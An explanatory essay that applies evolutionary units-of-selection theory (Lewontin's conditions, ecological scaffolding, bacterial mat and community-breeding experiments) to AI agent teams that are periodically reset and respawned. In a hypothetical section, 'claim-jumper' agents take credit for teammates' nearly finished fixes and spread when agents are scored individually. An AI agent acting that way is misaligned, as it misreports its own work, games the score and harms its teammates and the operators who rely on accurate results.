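# Resetting and respawning AI agent teams: when an imposed life cycle makes the team a unit of selection

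## Resets, respawning and the conditions for natural selection

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is a kind of thing whose members differ, leave different numbers of descendants because of those differences, and resemble their descendants. Single organisms are the standard example, but biologists have long argued about whether groups of organisms or of cells can also qualify. A similar question now arises in software, where engineers run groups of AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions towards a goal) as teams. Some engineers score the teams, discard most of them and start new ones from what they keep. This resembles breeding, but whether it is breeding, and what it breeds, depends on easily overlooked details of the procedure.

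In a hypothetical deployment, an operator starts twenty teams on Monday morning, each with four agents and its own copy of a large software project full of known bugs. That evening, a script counts the bugs each team has fixed, keeps the stored descriptions of the five best teams, deletes everything else, and starts four new teams from each description, so twenty teams are working again on Tuesday. This procedure may select teams, since the script ranks teams. But Monday's winners may simply have contained better agents, in which case the procedure selected agents that happened to be grouped into teams. It may also select the stored descriptions, since they are all that is kept from one day to the next. And if the five teams won only by luck, the procedure has not selected anything.

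An agent team here means a set of AI agents that work on one task together and run as one deployment. For example, Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes several copies of the coding tool Claude Code working from shared tasks. One session leads, assigns work and combines the results. Each of its teammates works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once), and they message one another directly.

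A team's configuration is the stored description it starts from: the models, prompts, roles, tools, memory files and rules of communication. *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reduces much the same list to a triple, T = (R, Π, M), where R is the roles, Π is how the agents coordinate and M is how they store and share what they learn. A running team also accumulates a great deal of state that is not in its configuration, such as conversations and half-finished edits. Resetting a team means ending its run and discarding some or all of that state. Respawning means starting a new team from material kept from an earlier one. A cycle is one round of founding, running, scoring, resetting and respawning, and the founder is whatever carries over to start a new group. The founder is a whole configuration in the bug-fixing deployment, while in biology it may be one cell or a sample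 of cells.

What a team's descendants inherit depends on how much the reset discards. If the script saves the memory files as they stand in the evening, what a team learned on Monday passes to its four descendants. They inherit only the original design if the script restores the files to their morning state.

### Three practices that look alike

Suppose first that all twenty teams started from the same configuration. Their scores would still differ, because language models' output is partly random and one good early guess can save hours. If the script then respawned the five best teams to make twenty new ones, the new teams would have the same configuration as the old ones, because the best teams had differed from the rest only by luck.

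A less obvious version of this appears in *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), an evaluation of workflows with several agents. *Do More Agents Help?* includes a method called EvoAgent, in which a language model writes new agent configurations by combining and altering old ones. Within a single task, this is a little like evolution. The implementation runs one round of combination and one of alteration. It uses the score to choose the one candidate that survives into the next round, but draws the parents of the other candidates at random. For the next task, the method builds a new population, and no prompt, answer or score carries over.

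Keeping the best configurations is different, and the operator in the opening example does this if the twenty configurations differ. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation study of software teams that mix people and AI agents, uses this type of search. The algorithm ranks a population of team configurations, sets aside the best as an elite, draws 80% of the parents from that elite and the rest more widely, and makes a changed copy of each parent. If the copy is identical to its parent, the algorithm discards the attempt and draws another. Both the ranking and the copying apply to the make-up of a whole team.

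An operator could also rebuild the teams from the best individual agents. The script would score all eighty agents separately, copy each of the top twenty four times, and assign the eighty copies at random to twenty new teams. The schedule would stay the same, with twenty teams working for a day before each reset, but the outcome can be the opposite.

A hypothetical example has two kinds of agent. Careful agents work through their own bugs. Claim-jumpers wait until a teammate has nearly solved something and then submit the fix as their own, which spoils some of the teammate's work. In a team of four with *k* claim-jumpers, each careful agent fixes 10 − 3*k* bugs a day and each claim-jumper fixes 18 − 3*k*, so the team fixes 40 − 4*k*. A lone claim-jumper therefore fixes 15 bugs and each of its teammates fixes 7. Their team fixes 36, compared with 40 for a team of only careful agents. Careful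 teams win if the script ranks teams, but claim-jumpers win if it ranks agents. When agents are ranked, four claim-jumpers among the eighty agents are enough for claim-jumpers to take over within a handful of cycles, after which the average team fixes 24 bugs a day.

The example depends on a collective-level trait, a feature of the group that depends on how its members are combined and is not just the sum of what each would do elsewhere. If each agent's output did not depend on its teammates, ranking teams and ranking agents would favour the same agents, and the choice between the two methods would affect little except the speed of selection.

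### Lewontin's conditions

The usual starting point for deciding what a process selects is a list of three conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and the contributions that parents and their offspring make to later generations must correlate (heredity). In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of its kind and offers two reformulations.

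The conditions are deliberately general. They don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin remarks that a population would evolve whether the correlation was "Mendelian, cytoplasmic, or cultural". They don't require competition for scarce resources either. Two bacterial strains in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster. The units need not be organisms. If "population" replaces "individual" in the list, the conditions describe how one population increases relative to others, and the same substitution works for genes, species and ecosystems. But Lewontin complained that there was almost no direct verification of selection on units other than the individual.

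Nothing in the list rules out a team of AI agents, then. Does the opening deployment meet it?

Variation requires that there be separate teams and that their Monday configurations differ. Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, tie each of Lewontin's conditions to a property that the objects themselves must have, and they tie variation to discreteness. Twenty teams that all wrote to one memory file would be hard to distinguish as twenty separate things. There must also be a population. In the system that Cao and colleagues built, a supervising agent diagnoses why a team has stalled and designs its successor. The system went through more than a hundred configurations on one task this way, but Cao and colleagues note that it has no population, so no configuration ever out-reproduces another, however much the team changes.

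Differential reproduction is plain enough: five configurations leave four descendants each and fifteen leave none.

Whether copying a file guarantees heredity depends on the version of the condition. Lewontin restated his list in 1985, and the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces the later wording, in which offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. A verbatim copy meets that condition. It can fail to meet the 1970 version, which requires a correlation in reproductive success between parents and offspring. If Monday's bugs were in the web interface and Tuesday's are in the database, a perfect copy of Monday's best configuration may do no better than the rest on Tuesday.

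Animal and plant breeders measure how much of the parents' advantage passes to their descendants by calculating the realized heritability, which is the descendants' gain divided by the parents' advantage. Suppose the twenty teams average 30 bugs on Monday and the five winners average 38, an advantage of 8. If the winners' descendants average 38 on Tuesday, on bugs of the same difficulty, the whole advantage has passed on and the realized heritability is 1. If they average 34, half of it has passed on and the realized heritability is 0.5. If they average 30, the winners' advantage was luck and the realized heritability is 0.

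Even when heritability is perfect, selection by exact copying soon stops. Suppose scores depend only on configuration, with no noise, and Monday evening leaves five configurations with four teams each. On Tuesday the four teams with the best configuration take the first four places and a team with the second-best takes the fifth, so Wednesday starts with sixteen teams of the best configuration and four of the second-best. On Wednesday evening the best configuration takes all five places. All the teams are then the same, so Lewontin's first condition, variation, no longer holds. Selection can continue only if the procedure alters some of its copies.

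The teams themselves are deleted every night, so one could object that all this concerns only their configurations. The objection has some force, and biologists long ago faced a similar one about genes and bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains the distinction they drew between replicators and interactors. A replicator is something that gets copied, while an interactor deals with its surroundings as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. Here the configuration is the replicator and the running team is the interactor. Calling the team a unit of selection means that teams interact with their surroundings and that their configurations pass on whatever led some to be copied more than others.

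It also matters whether respawning counts as reproduction, since no running process survives the reset. The philosopher James Griesemer holds that offspring must be made partly from their parents' material and must then develop, which would exclude a team started from a text file. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, replies with the example of retroviruses such as HIV, which evolve readily even though the infected cell manufactures every part of a new virus particle and the parent contributes only its form. The example seems to show decisively that natural selection doesn't require parents to pass on material, even if one reserves the word "reproduction" for cases where they do.

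Godfrey-Smith gives the harder case of a buffalo herd that grows and splits in two, where it is unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have. His standard for reproduction is permissive, requiring only that we know who came from whom and roughly where one thing ends and another begins. That standard is enough to distinguish the two kinds of breeding described above. When the script copies whole configurations, each of Tuesday's teams has exactly one parent team. When it assigns the best agents to teams at random, every agent still has a parent, but a new team's four members may come from four different teams, none of which can reasonably be called the new team's parent.

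### Counting members or counting teams

Biologists distinguish two ways to measure a group's success. Under multilevel selection 1, it is the number of offspring the group's members leave, wherever those offspring end up. Under multilevel selection 2, it is the number of new groups the group founds.

The opening deployment is a case of multilevel selection 2, because a team's success is measured by how many new teams it founds, which is either four or none. It would be a case of multilevel selection 1 if each agent left one copy for every bug it fixed, and new teams were drawn at random from a common pool of all the copies. A team's success would then be measured by how many copies its agents added to the pool.

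Two teams made up of the careful agents and claim-jumpers described earlier are enough to show the effect of grouping. If one team is all careful agents and the other all claim-jumpers, the first puts 40 copies into the pool and the second 24, so the careful share of the population rises from 50% to 62.5%. If each team instead has two agents of each kind, the careful ones fix 4 bugs apiece and the claim-jumpers 12. Each team then contributes 8 careful copies and 24 claim-jumpers, and the careful share falls to 25%. Both cases start with the same eight agents, who fix 64 bugs in total, so the difference comes only from how they are grouped.

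Under the original rule, the better team founds all the new ones. If the two kinds are in separate teams, claim-jumpers disappear after one cycle. If both teams are mixed, each scores 32, and claim-jumpers stay at exactly half whichever team is copied, because copying a whole configuration preserves its proportion of claim-jumpers.

Which count to use depends on the question. Counting members explains why a kind of agent spreads, with teams treated as surroundings that help or hinder it. Counting teams explains why a kind of team spreads, even when a team's score is just the sum of independent efforts, so a team can be a unit of selection without having any collective-level trait. The number of teams founded is more direct evidence of whether teams themselves are under selection, because a team whose members go into a pool influences the next generation but has no descendant teams in it.

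### What a Darwinian individual has in addition

A team can meet Lewontin's conditions without having become something like an organism. The biologist and philosopher David Hull encouraged the opposite view when he argued that only individuals can take part in selection. Prieto, in *Individuality and Selection Redux*, tests that view against eleven concepts of a unit of selection or evolutionary individual and finds that most of them demand so little that a loose collection with vague boundaries and a short life can qualify. Lewontin's own concept is among the least demanding.

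A Darwinian individual here means a unit of selection that reproduces as a whole and whose parts have largely lost the ability to evolve separately. An animal's cells have nearly lost that ability. They divide as the body's development requires, and their separate evolution is mostly confined to accidents such as cancer. Godfrey-Smith uses the term more broadly, for any member of a population that evolves by natural selection, including genes, and ranks cases by degree. The narrower sense fits the upper end of his scale.

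A thought experiment by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey shows how groups could be units of selection without being anything like organisms. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he imagines a state that assigns people to groups, forbids them to move or to have children outside their group, splits any group that reaches a set target, and replaces failed groups with the products of those splits. The groups would undergo artificial selection for as long as the state enforced the rules. This is an example of what Rainey and others call ecological scaffolding, the idea that outside conditions can supply groups with variation, reproduction and heredity. But people would still gain by breaking the rules that disadvantaged them, and Rainey thinks the chance of such groups ever sustaining the arrangement themselves is negligible.

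The bug-fixing teams are in much the same position. A script reproduces them. The operator could remove any one of the agents and put it to work elsewhere, and if the operator changed one line of the script to rank agents instead of teams, selection on teams would stop that evening.

### Five tests

The following questions bring these distinctions to bear on actual systems, living or artificial. Most cases turn on one or two of them.

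1. Is membership fixed for the cycle? If agents or cells move between groups before the scoring, a group's result partly belongs to others, and the differences between groups tend to wash out. Rainey's imaginary state bans migration for this reason.

2. What is scored? A procedure can rank groups by a joint result, or rank the members one by one. It may also rank groups and then let only certain members of the winning group reproduce, so one has to look at what the score entitles to descendants as well as at what it measures.

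3. What founds the next team? A whole configuration preserves the combination that earned the score, and a draw from a common pool breaks it up. Founding a group from very little material, such as a single cell or one copied agent, is a bottleneck: the members start out alike, which leaves selection among them little to work on.

4. Do new teams resemble their parents? This calls for a measurement, since a faithful copy may still perform no better than average. The natural comparison is between the descendants of the winners and the descendants of teams picked at random.

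5. Does anything multiply or compete inside the team during a cycle? Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal hereditary particle crowds out the normal one within the cell, although a mould with only the abnormal kind dies. Selection among the particles runs one way and selection among the moulds the other. In the bug-fixing deployment the agents compete for credit, but none of them can make copies of itself before evening. Give them that power, and let the script save each team as it stands at the end of the day, and claim-jumpers could spread inside the very teams that the operator is breeding for careful work.

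## Cells in patches: how a fixed dispersal time makes groups evolve

Animals and plants descend from single-celled organisms, and it is hard to explain how groups of cells began to reproduce as groups. Selection among groups can't explain it, because that selection requires groups that already reproduce, with some leaving more descendant groups than others. *Ecological scaffolding*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account of research in Rainey's laboratory, gives the example of a mutation that makes cells stick together. The resulting clump grows as its cells divide, but it is an evolutionary dead end if it can't make new clumps.

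Cells sometimes already have an ability that can serve a new function in groups. Snowflake yeast, a laboratory strain whose daughter cells stay attached, grows in clusters. A cluster reproduces when some of its cells die and it breaks where they were, and single yeast cells could already die in this way. Ecological scaffolding is meant for cases where cells have no such ability. The institute's example is a pond with reeds. Bacteria that need oxygen form mats at the surface, each attached to a reed, and from time to time a mat grows too heavy and sinks. If cells from a surviving mat then settle on the empty reed, one mat has in effect replaced another. The gaps between reeds keep the mats distinct, and each new mat resembles the one it descends from. Mats then meet Lewontin's conditions, although no cell has evolved any means of reproducing a mat.

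### Sixty-four patches

A computer model shows that groups can evolve even when their surroundings supply very little. Rainey and two others built the model, and all three later joined Bourrat and colleagues on a 2024 paper that uses it as the main example.

Each cycle starts with 64 patches, each holding one cell and a million units of a resource that is never replenished. A cell lives for one unit of time on average. It divides at a rate equal to its growth rate multiplied by the fraction of the resource that remains, and each division uses up one unit of the resource. With a growth rate of 1.8, the population in a patch grows until the remaining fraction falls to 1/1.8, or about 56%, after which deaths outnumber divisions. About 2% of divisions produce a mutant whose growth rate is 0.05 higher or lower than its parent's, up to a cap of 2.

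Dispersal happens at a fixed time, T. The program picks a patch with probability proportional to the number of living cells in it, then takes one of those cells at random to found a new patch. It does this 64 times, discards everything else and gives each new patch a full supply of the resource. This is equivalent to pooling all the living cells and drawing 64 of them. Because each new patch has a single founder, it also has exactly one parent patch, so one can count a patch's descendants in either cells or patches.

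The modellers started with cells whose growth rate was 1.8 and ran the model 50 times at each of two dispersal times, with 200 cycles per run. At that growth rate, a patch's population peaks at about time 16.5. The model's equations give nearly 120,000 cells at the peak and only a few hundred by time 30.

With T = 10, dispersal comes while every population is still growing exponentially, and cells that divide faster have more descendants by then. The growth rate rose to its cap of 2. The equations imply that this increases the number of cells in a patch at dispersal from about 3,000 to about 20,000.

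With T = 30, the growth rate fell to about 1.4, while the average number of cells per patch at dispersal rose from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Fast cells multiplied more quickly than slow cells in the same patch, as they did with T = 10. But a patch full of fast cells exhausted its resource early and was nearly empty at dispersal. A patch whose founder has a growth rate of 1.4 peaks at only about 45,000 cells, compared with 120,000 for the original type, but it peaks at about time 31, almost exactly when the program counts the cells.

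It is essential that each patch has a single founder. Mutants appear only after a patch has grown a great deal, so they are still few at dispersal, and a slow founder's descendants spend most of the cycle among other slow cells. If fast and slow cells founded patches together, the fast ones would take over each patch.

The growth rate doesn't change when T equals the starting population's peak time. By then, a patch with a slightly faster founder has passed its peak, one with a slightly slower founder hasn't reached it, and both hold fewer cells than a patch of the original type. Whether a given T favors faster or slower growth therefore depends on when dispersal comes relative to the growth and decline inside the patch. For any starting growth rate above 1, some dispersal times push the rate up and others push it down.

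The cycle need not be perfectly regular. When the modellers let the growing time vary at random from patch to patch around an average of 30, the growth rate still fell, but it took longer to settle, at a slightly higher level, and the average patch ended up smaller. Random differences in the supply of resource had similar effects. The response continues as long as a patch's size still correlates with its founder's growth rate, which is another form of the heredity condition. Irregular timing weakens this correlation because some patches leave many descendants only because they were counted at a lucky moment.

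### Helper cells and the reduction of group traits

It is tempting to say that the patches in the T = 30 runs evolved restraint. The modellers warn against treating them as even the simplest multicellular organisms. Changes in the growth rate of cells fully explain what happened to the patches, and if one removed the patches and the periodic dispersal, the patches' Darwinian properties would vanish at once. (The chapter on bacterial communities bred for their colour takes up what happens when an imposed cycle stops.)

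The warning is right that growth rate is a trait of individual cells, since one could measure it in a cell that had never shared a patch with others. But the advantage of a low growth rate depends on grouping, because a slow cell gains nothing by sparing a resource that fast neighbours then use. So the model shows selection for a trait of individual cells under conditions that only grouping provides.

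An extension of the model produces something that is harder to describe as a trait of single cells. The ordinary cells, called G, now have a second heritable trait, the probability *q* that a division yields a helper cell, called S, instead of another G. Helpers consume the resource but can't divide or disperse. If they do nothing useful, *q* evolves to zero whatever the dispersal time. The modellers then let helpers assist dispersal, as they might by attracting whatever carries the cells away. The chance that the program picks a patch becomes proportional to

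(1 + 0.02 × number of helpers) × number of G cells,

so that fifty helpers double the chances of a patch with a given number of G cells. With T = 30, *q* rose from zero to about 0.15. The growth rate settled higher than it had without useful helpers, because making helpers slows the increase of G cells and so delays the peak.

With dispersal at T = 10, helpers didn't spread. While a patch's population is still growing exponentially, each division that produces a helper loses the patch more G cells than the helper adds. Helpers could spread at T = 10 only when the modellers raised the cap on growth rate enough for populations to exhaust their patches before dispersal. Cycle length therefore affects whether a division of labour can evolve, as well as how fast cells grow.

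The share of helpers is a better candidate for a collective-level trait than growth rate, because a single cell can't have a ratio of helpers to G cells. Helpers also leave no descendants, so their own reproduction can't explain why they exist. Inside a patch, a mutant that makes fewer helpers outgrows its neighbours. Helpers spread only because patches that contain them send out more founders.

Even so, the trait reduces to the members in one sense. The founder's value of *q* and its growth rate, together with the size of the patch, predict how many helpers there will be. Patches inherit nothing that cells don't. But we can't explain why *q* evolved to 0.15 by looking at cells without their patches. What members do may thus fully explain a group trait, even if the trait spread because of selection among groups. Much of the disagreement about reduction comes from treating these two claims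 as one.

### Bacterial mats in glass vials

The model followed laboratory work on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In unshaken broth, the bacteria soon use up the oxygen below the surface. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders then have an advantage, because they overproduce a glue that holds cells together in a mat at the surface, where there is air. Making the glue uses resources, however, and further mutants called smooth cells stop making it while still benefiting from the mat's access to air. These cheats multiply until the mat weakens and collapses.

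In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues made the cheats, which were smooth cells, the mats' means of reproduction. One wrinkly cell founded a mat in a glass vial. After six days the mat had to be intact and to have produced smooth cells, which the researchers moved to a fresh vial. Over the next three days those cells had to produce wrinkly ones again, and a single colony of the most common wrinkly type founded the next mat. A line that failed at any step went extinct.

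In a trial with 120 lines and no replacement of failures, every line was extinct by the sixth cycle, mostly because mats had not produced enough smooth cells in time. The researchers then divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population replaced it. About five of the eight lines in a population failed in each cycle, so selection for completing the cycle was strong, although nobody ranked the survivors.

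After ten cycles, the lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors when each competed against a marked strain, but each mat contained fewer cells. The lines had also become quicker and more reliable at producing the type of cell the next phase needed. Smooth cells grew no faster than before, which suggests selection had acted on the rate of switching between the two types.

The researchers found the mechanism in the most successful line. A mutation in a gene called *mutS* had disabled part of the cell's repair of copying errors. Such errors are common in runs of identical DNA letters, and *wspR*, one of the genes needed for the glue, contains a run of seven. Gaining a letter there turned the gene off, and losing it turned the gene back on. When the researchers repaired *mutS*, the line became much worse at getting through its cycle.

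A control treatment used the same vials, schedule and replacement rule, but wrinkly cells founded both phases and the researchers discarded the cheats. Lines improved here too, but so did the number of cells per mat, and the cells' better performance was enough to explain the lines' improvement. The rate of switching to smooth cells fell. Repeatedly founding, testing and replacing lines was therefore not enough to favour a trait that served the line at the expense of cell numbers. The life cycle also had to be one that cells couldn't complete just by growing well.

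*Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity* (Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues, 2020) reported another treatment run at the same time. This treatment kept the two-phase cycle and the single-cell founding of each mat. The only change was that, after six days, the researchers pooled the smooth cells from all the surviving mats in a population of eight and used the mixture to start all eight vials of the three-day phase. When lines stayed separate, mats got better at leaving offspring and had fewer cells. With pooling, their success at leaving offspring did not change significantly and cell numbers rose.

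Pooling made cells from different mats compete directly for three days, which favored those that reached high numbers. It also removed the differences between groups, because a mat that happened to produce smooth cells early contributed most of the pool, and its descendants were likely to take over all eight vials at once. That left little variation for selection among mats to act on. In the ancestral strains, those with a higher density of wrinkly cells also tended to switch at a lower rate (a correlation of −0.7 across 15 strains), so selection for high numbers limited switching.

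The patch model also pools its cells, in effect, but its patches still evolve because each cell drawn from the pool goes straight into a patch of its own. The pooled bacteria, by contrast, had three days to multiply together before the researchers chose a founder. A single-cell founder preserves a group's character only if its ancestors haven't just been competing in a mixture.

Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) tested the genetic switch further in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*. They took the most successful line through ten more cycles, alongside a version in which they had disabled the switch by repairing *mutS*. Each version had 48 lines in ordinary vials and 48 in vials twice as wide. Mats initially collapsed far more often in the wide vials (40 of 96 in the first cycle, against 3 of 96 in ordinary vials). Lines with the switch went extinct less often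 in both sizes. Among the lines without it in wide vials, every survivor at the end descended from a single vial in the second cycle. In one treatment that began without the switch, rapid switching evolved again through a different repair gene, *mutL*, so the original switch is unlikely to have been just an accident of one line's history.

The 2014 and 2020 papers described the fitness of mats as "decoupled" from that of cells, since one rose while the other fell. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, who include three of the original experimenters, withdrew that description in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022). The experimenters had measured the success of mats over a whole cycle but that of cells only during the growth of a mat. Measured over the same several cycles, the two must change together: if the number of mats doubles and their typical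 size stays the same, the number of cells has doubled too. The experiments do show a change in traits, in which cells switched faster but, in exchange, reached a lower density. The same correction applies to the slow cells of the patch model, which lose to fast cells within a patch but are the fitter type over many cycles with T = 30.

### Group selection under another name?

Sceptics can object that none of this is new, since biologists have long had models in which groups form, grow, mix and form again. The trait-group models of the biologist David Sloan Wilson explain cooperation by multilevel selection 1, with new groups drawn from a common pool. Kin selection theory explains the same behaviour by how closely helpers are related to those they help. Under its central result, Hamilton's rule, a gene for a costly helpful behaviour can spread if *rB* > *C*, where *C* is the cost to the helper,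 *B* the benefit to others and *r* their relatedness. Cells in a patch that grows from one cell are near-identical relatives, so *r* is close to 1 and, unsurprisingly, restraint and sterile helpers evolve there.

Jones, Meynell and colleagues, who were not involved in the patch model, give the objection some support in *The role of the ecological scaffold* (2023). They report a consensus that kin selection and multilevel selection are much the same theory. They also call scaffolding "arguably implicit" in existing explanations of altruism, since those already assume that the environment separates and mixes groups.

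The modellers accept the resemblance to earlier group-selection models but say they are answering a different question. The older models assume that groups exist and are used to study how costly behaviour survives in them, while scaffolding is meant to explain where the boundaries, reproduction and parentage of groups come from. Cells in a patch are related because the environment starts each patch with a single cell, so high relatedness is a consequence of the scaffold. Bourrat and colleagues add that cheating, usually the central problem, becomes secondary on this view to the harder problem of how groups come to do without the scaffold, a process they call endogenization. They describe scaffolding as a change of perspective that can suggest testable hypotheses but isn't one itself, and they concede that the most general versions of kin selection theory can include the structure of the environment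 in the calculation of relatedness.

The objection seems to me correct about the arithmetic of the patch model. Hamilton's rule, suitably applied, should predict the same outcomes, and pooling the smooth cells could equally be described as lowering relatedness. But relatedness is a summary of how groups formed, and finding out whether a given procedure selects groups requires looking at the procedure itself. The useful part of the scaffolding account is its list of things to check: what separates the groups, what founds them, when the count is taken, and whether lineages mix beforehand.

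Jones and colleagues also show that a scaffold can spread a helpful trait with no selection in its favour. They simulated microbes in which altruists consume 2% less of a nutrient than selfish cells do but release something that lowers everyone's death rate. A lone altruist's descendants took over a selfish population about 4 times in 100,000 when nutrients were plentiful, and about 4 times in 100 when nutrients were very scarce. The second rate is close to the 6 in 100 expected if altruism carried no disadvantage, because scarcity made populations so small that chance mattered more than the disadvantage. Patches and periodic mixing could then spread altruism to all the groups, again by chance. The spread of a trait that helps groups is therefore not enough to show that groups were selected for it.

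### From patches to agent teams

Much of the model applies to the bug-fixing teams. A patch corresponds to a team with its own copy of the project, dispersal to respawning, and T to the reset interval. Changing the interval can change which configurations win, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

Suppose that hasty teams fix 12 bugs an hour for three hours, after which their careless fixes create new bugs and their net total falls by 2 an hour. Careful teams fix 6 an hour throughout. After three hours the hasty teams lead by 36 to 18, but after eight hours they trail by 26 to 48. The two draw level at five and a quarter hours, so an operator who resets the teams before then selects for hasty configurations, and one who resets them later selects for careful ones. As in the patches, the outcome depends on when the count is taken relative to how the work develops.

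The equivalent of pooling the mats would be for the operator to merge the memory files of all the surviving teams and start every new team from the result. The teams would lose most of the differences that ranking depends on. It would be worse still if notes competed for space in the merged file before the new teams started, because notes would be selected for staying in the file, whether or not they helped a team.

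But in many agent teams, including the bug-fixing ones, members can't copy themselves during a cycle, so selection within the team doesn't oppose selection between teams as it does in the patches. A single founder, which keeps fast mutants rare in the patches, is therefore much less important, and a whole mixed configuration can be copied without the risk of founding a patch with a mixture of cells. The conflict returns where programs or agents do copy themselves within a group, as in the program-search systems discussed later, and a longer cycle then gives the faster copiers more time to spread before the reset.

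## Bacterial communities bred for their colour

A patch or mat that grows from a single cell starts with members that are alike, but most agent teams are mixtures whose members do different jobs. A mixture is harder to pass on because its proportions can shift even if every member copies itself perfectly. Rainey describes an experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell bred mixtures of bacteria for their colour. Their experiment is the closest laboratory counterpart to an operator who scores teams, deletes the worst and starts new ones from the rest.

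The experiment used two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differ only in their fluorescent protein, which is red in one and green in the other. An equal mixture looks yellow. Rogers and McConnell put equal numbers of both strains into 60 wells of a plastic plate. After 48 hours they measured the colour of each well, discarded the 30 communities furthest from an equal mixture, and took two samples of about 100 cells from each of the other 30. They used each sample to start a community in a fresh well, for a total of 60 again. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or ten weeks.

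In a control line, the 30 parent communities were picked at random. Green cells grow faster than red ones, and by the end they had taken over the control communities, while mixed communities persisted in the selected line. Only the choice of parents differed between the two lines, so ranking the communities must have offset the advantage that green cells had inside them.

Colour is clearly a collective-level trait, since no single cell is yellow. The ranking doesn't consistently favour one kind of cell, because it helps red cells when communities have too much green and would help green cells if they had too much red. Cells can't move between wells, the score belongs to the whole well, and each new community has exactly one parent, all of which points to selection on communities. The case is weakest on whether new communities resemble their parents.

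### Sampling error at founding

A yellow community can easily have offspring that aren't yellow, partly because green cells grow faster than red ones. If the ratio of green to red rose by 10% each cycle, an equal mixture would become 28 parts green to one part red after 35 cycles.

Chance matters too. If a share *p* of the parent's cells is red, the red share in a sample of *n* cells varies around *p* with a standard deviation of

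√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For samples of 100 cells from an equal mixture, the standard deviation of the red share is 5 percentage points, and about 4% of samples fall outside 40% to 60% red. With 10 cells, the standard deviation is 16 points and about a third of samples fall outside that range. With one cell, every offspring community has a single colour.

The errors also build up. A sample that happens to be 55% red grows into a community about 55% red, and its offspring then vary around 55%. Even if both strains grew equally fast, 35 cycles of random choice with 100-cell samples would typically leave communities about 27 points away from an equal mixture. No interaction between the strains favours the scarcer one, so only the ranking keeps the colour from drifting.

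Operators avoid this problem if they copy a team's whole configuration, but not if they rebuild teams from a sample of members. Suppose a winning team has two programmers and two testers, and the operator fills each place in a new team with a copy of a randomly chosen member. Only three in eight new teams will have two of each, and one in eight will be all programmers or all testers.

Founding samples can be too large, because sampling error helps create the differences between communities that ranking depends on. In *The success of artificial selection for collective composition hinges on initial and target values*, Lee, Shou and Park (2025) modelled ten communities, each a mixture of two types, one dividing about 6% faster than the other. The community closest to a target mixture founded all ten communities of the next cycle. With 1,000 founding cells per community, the breeder could not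 reach a target of half and half, and the fast type settled at about 70%. With about 700 founders or fewer, the breeder could reach any target.

The model's equations explain the failure. Starting from half, the fast type's share rises by about 3.6 percentage points while the communities grow. With 1,000 founders, the best of the ten communities typically has a share only about 2.8 points below the average, so selecting it doesn't fully offset the rise. With 100 founders, the best community is nearly 9 points below the average. Using smaller samples helps much more than having more communities to choose from.

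An even mix is also an especially hard target because the fast type's share changes most in a cycle when it is in the middle of its range, which is where a breeder of yellow communities has to hold it. The share changes little when the fast type is rare or when nearly every cell is already fast.

### How a mixture can come to correct itself

Small samples give the breeder more to choose from, but they don't help a winning community pass on its colour. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020) used a computer model to test whether selection on communities could improve heredity. The model has 1,000 communities of red and blue cells, and the target is purple, again an equal mixture. Each community starts with 15 cells from a single parent community. After a period of growth, the program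 discards the 200 communities furthest from the target and replaces them with extra offspring of randomly chosen survivors. Cells die more often when they are crowded. Mutations can change how fast a cell type grows and how strongly it crowds cells of the other colour.

Red cells initially grew one and a half times as fast as blue ones. When the program discarded communities at random, purple disappeared in fewer than ten cycles. When it ranked them instead, purple survived at first for the same reason yellow did in the wells, which biologists call stochastic correction. The program kept removing the worst communities, while a few good ones kept arising by chance. Most communities were still far too red for a few tens of cycles. The trend then reversed, the spread of colours began to narrow after about 1,000 cycles, and the average reached the target by about cycle 7,000.

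In cycle 3, every mixture became redder between the community's founding and its scoring by the program, and without sampling error red would have taken over within six cycles. In cycle 9,000, communities founded with too much red became less red and those with too little became redder, so almost any founding mixture ended close to half and half within a single cycle. The modellers call this developmental correction because it resembles the way an embryo can reach a normal adult form despite disturbances.

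The correction evolved in two steps. First, both types came to grow faster, so communities filled up before the program scored them. When there is plenty of room, the faster-growing type increases its share whatever the mixture, but in a full community the numbers depend on how the types crowd each other. Then red cells came to limit blue ones, while blue cells had almost no effect on red.

The model's equations show why this works. Red cells on their own level off at 1,875 and blue cells on their own at 5,000. Once blue has no effect on red, red reaches 1,875 however many blue cells there are. The effect of red on blue evolves towards the strength at which blue also levels off at 1,875. A community founded with too few red cells takes longer to get there but ends with the same mixture, provided that it has enough time and at least one founder of each colour. (An equal mixture gives a 15-cell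 sample of only one colour about once in 16,000 draws.)

Ranking communities can favour such an interaction because it makes offspring communities more likely to resemble their parent. Rainey gives a hypothetical case in which only one in ten offspring communities closely resembles its parent. A mutant red cell then appears in one community and interacts with the other strain so that half of that community's offspring resemble it closely. If only close matches survive the next round, that community has five times as many surviving offspring as the others, although it was no closer to the target colour than they were. The advantage appears only in the next generation, so it depends on the breeder selecting for the same colour each time.

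Interactions between red and blue were essential. When Doulcier and colleagues removed competition from the model and let only growth rates evolve, red and blue came to grow equally fast. That ended the drift towards red, but sampling errors still accumulated and the program had to keep culling.

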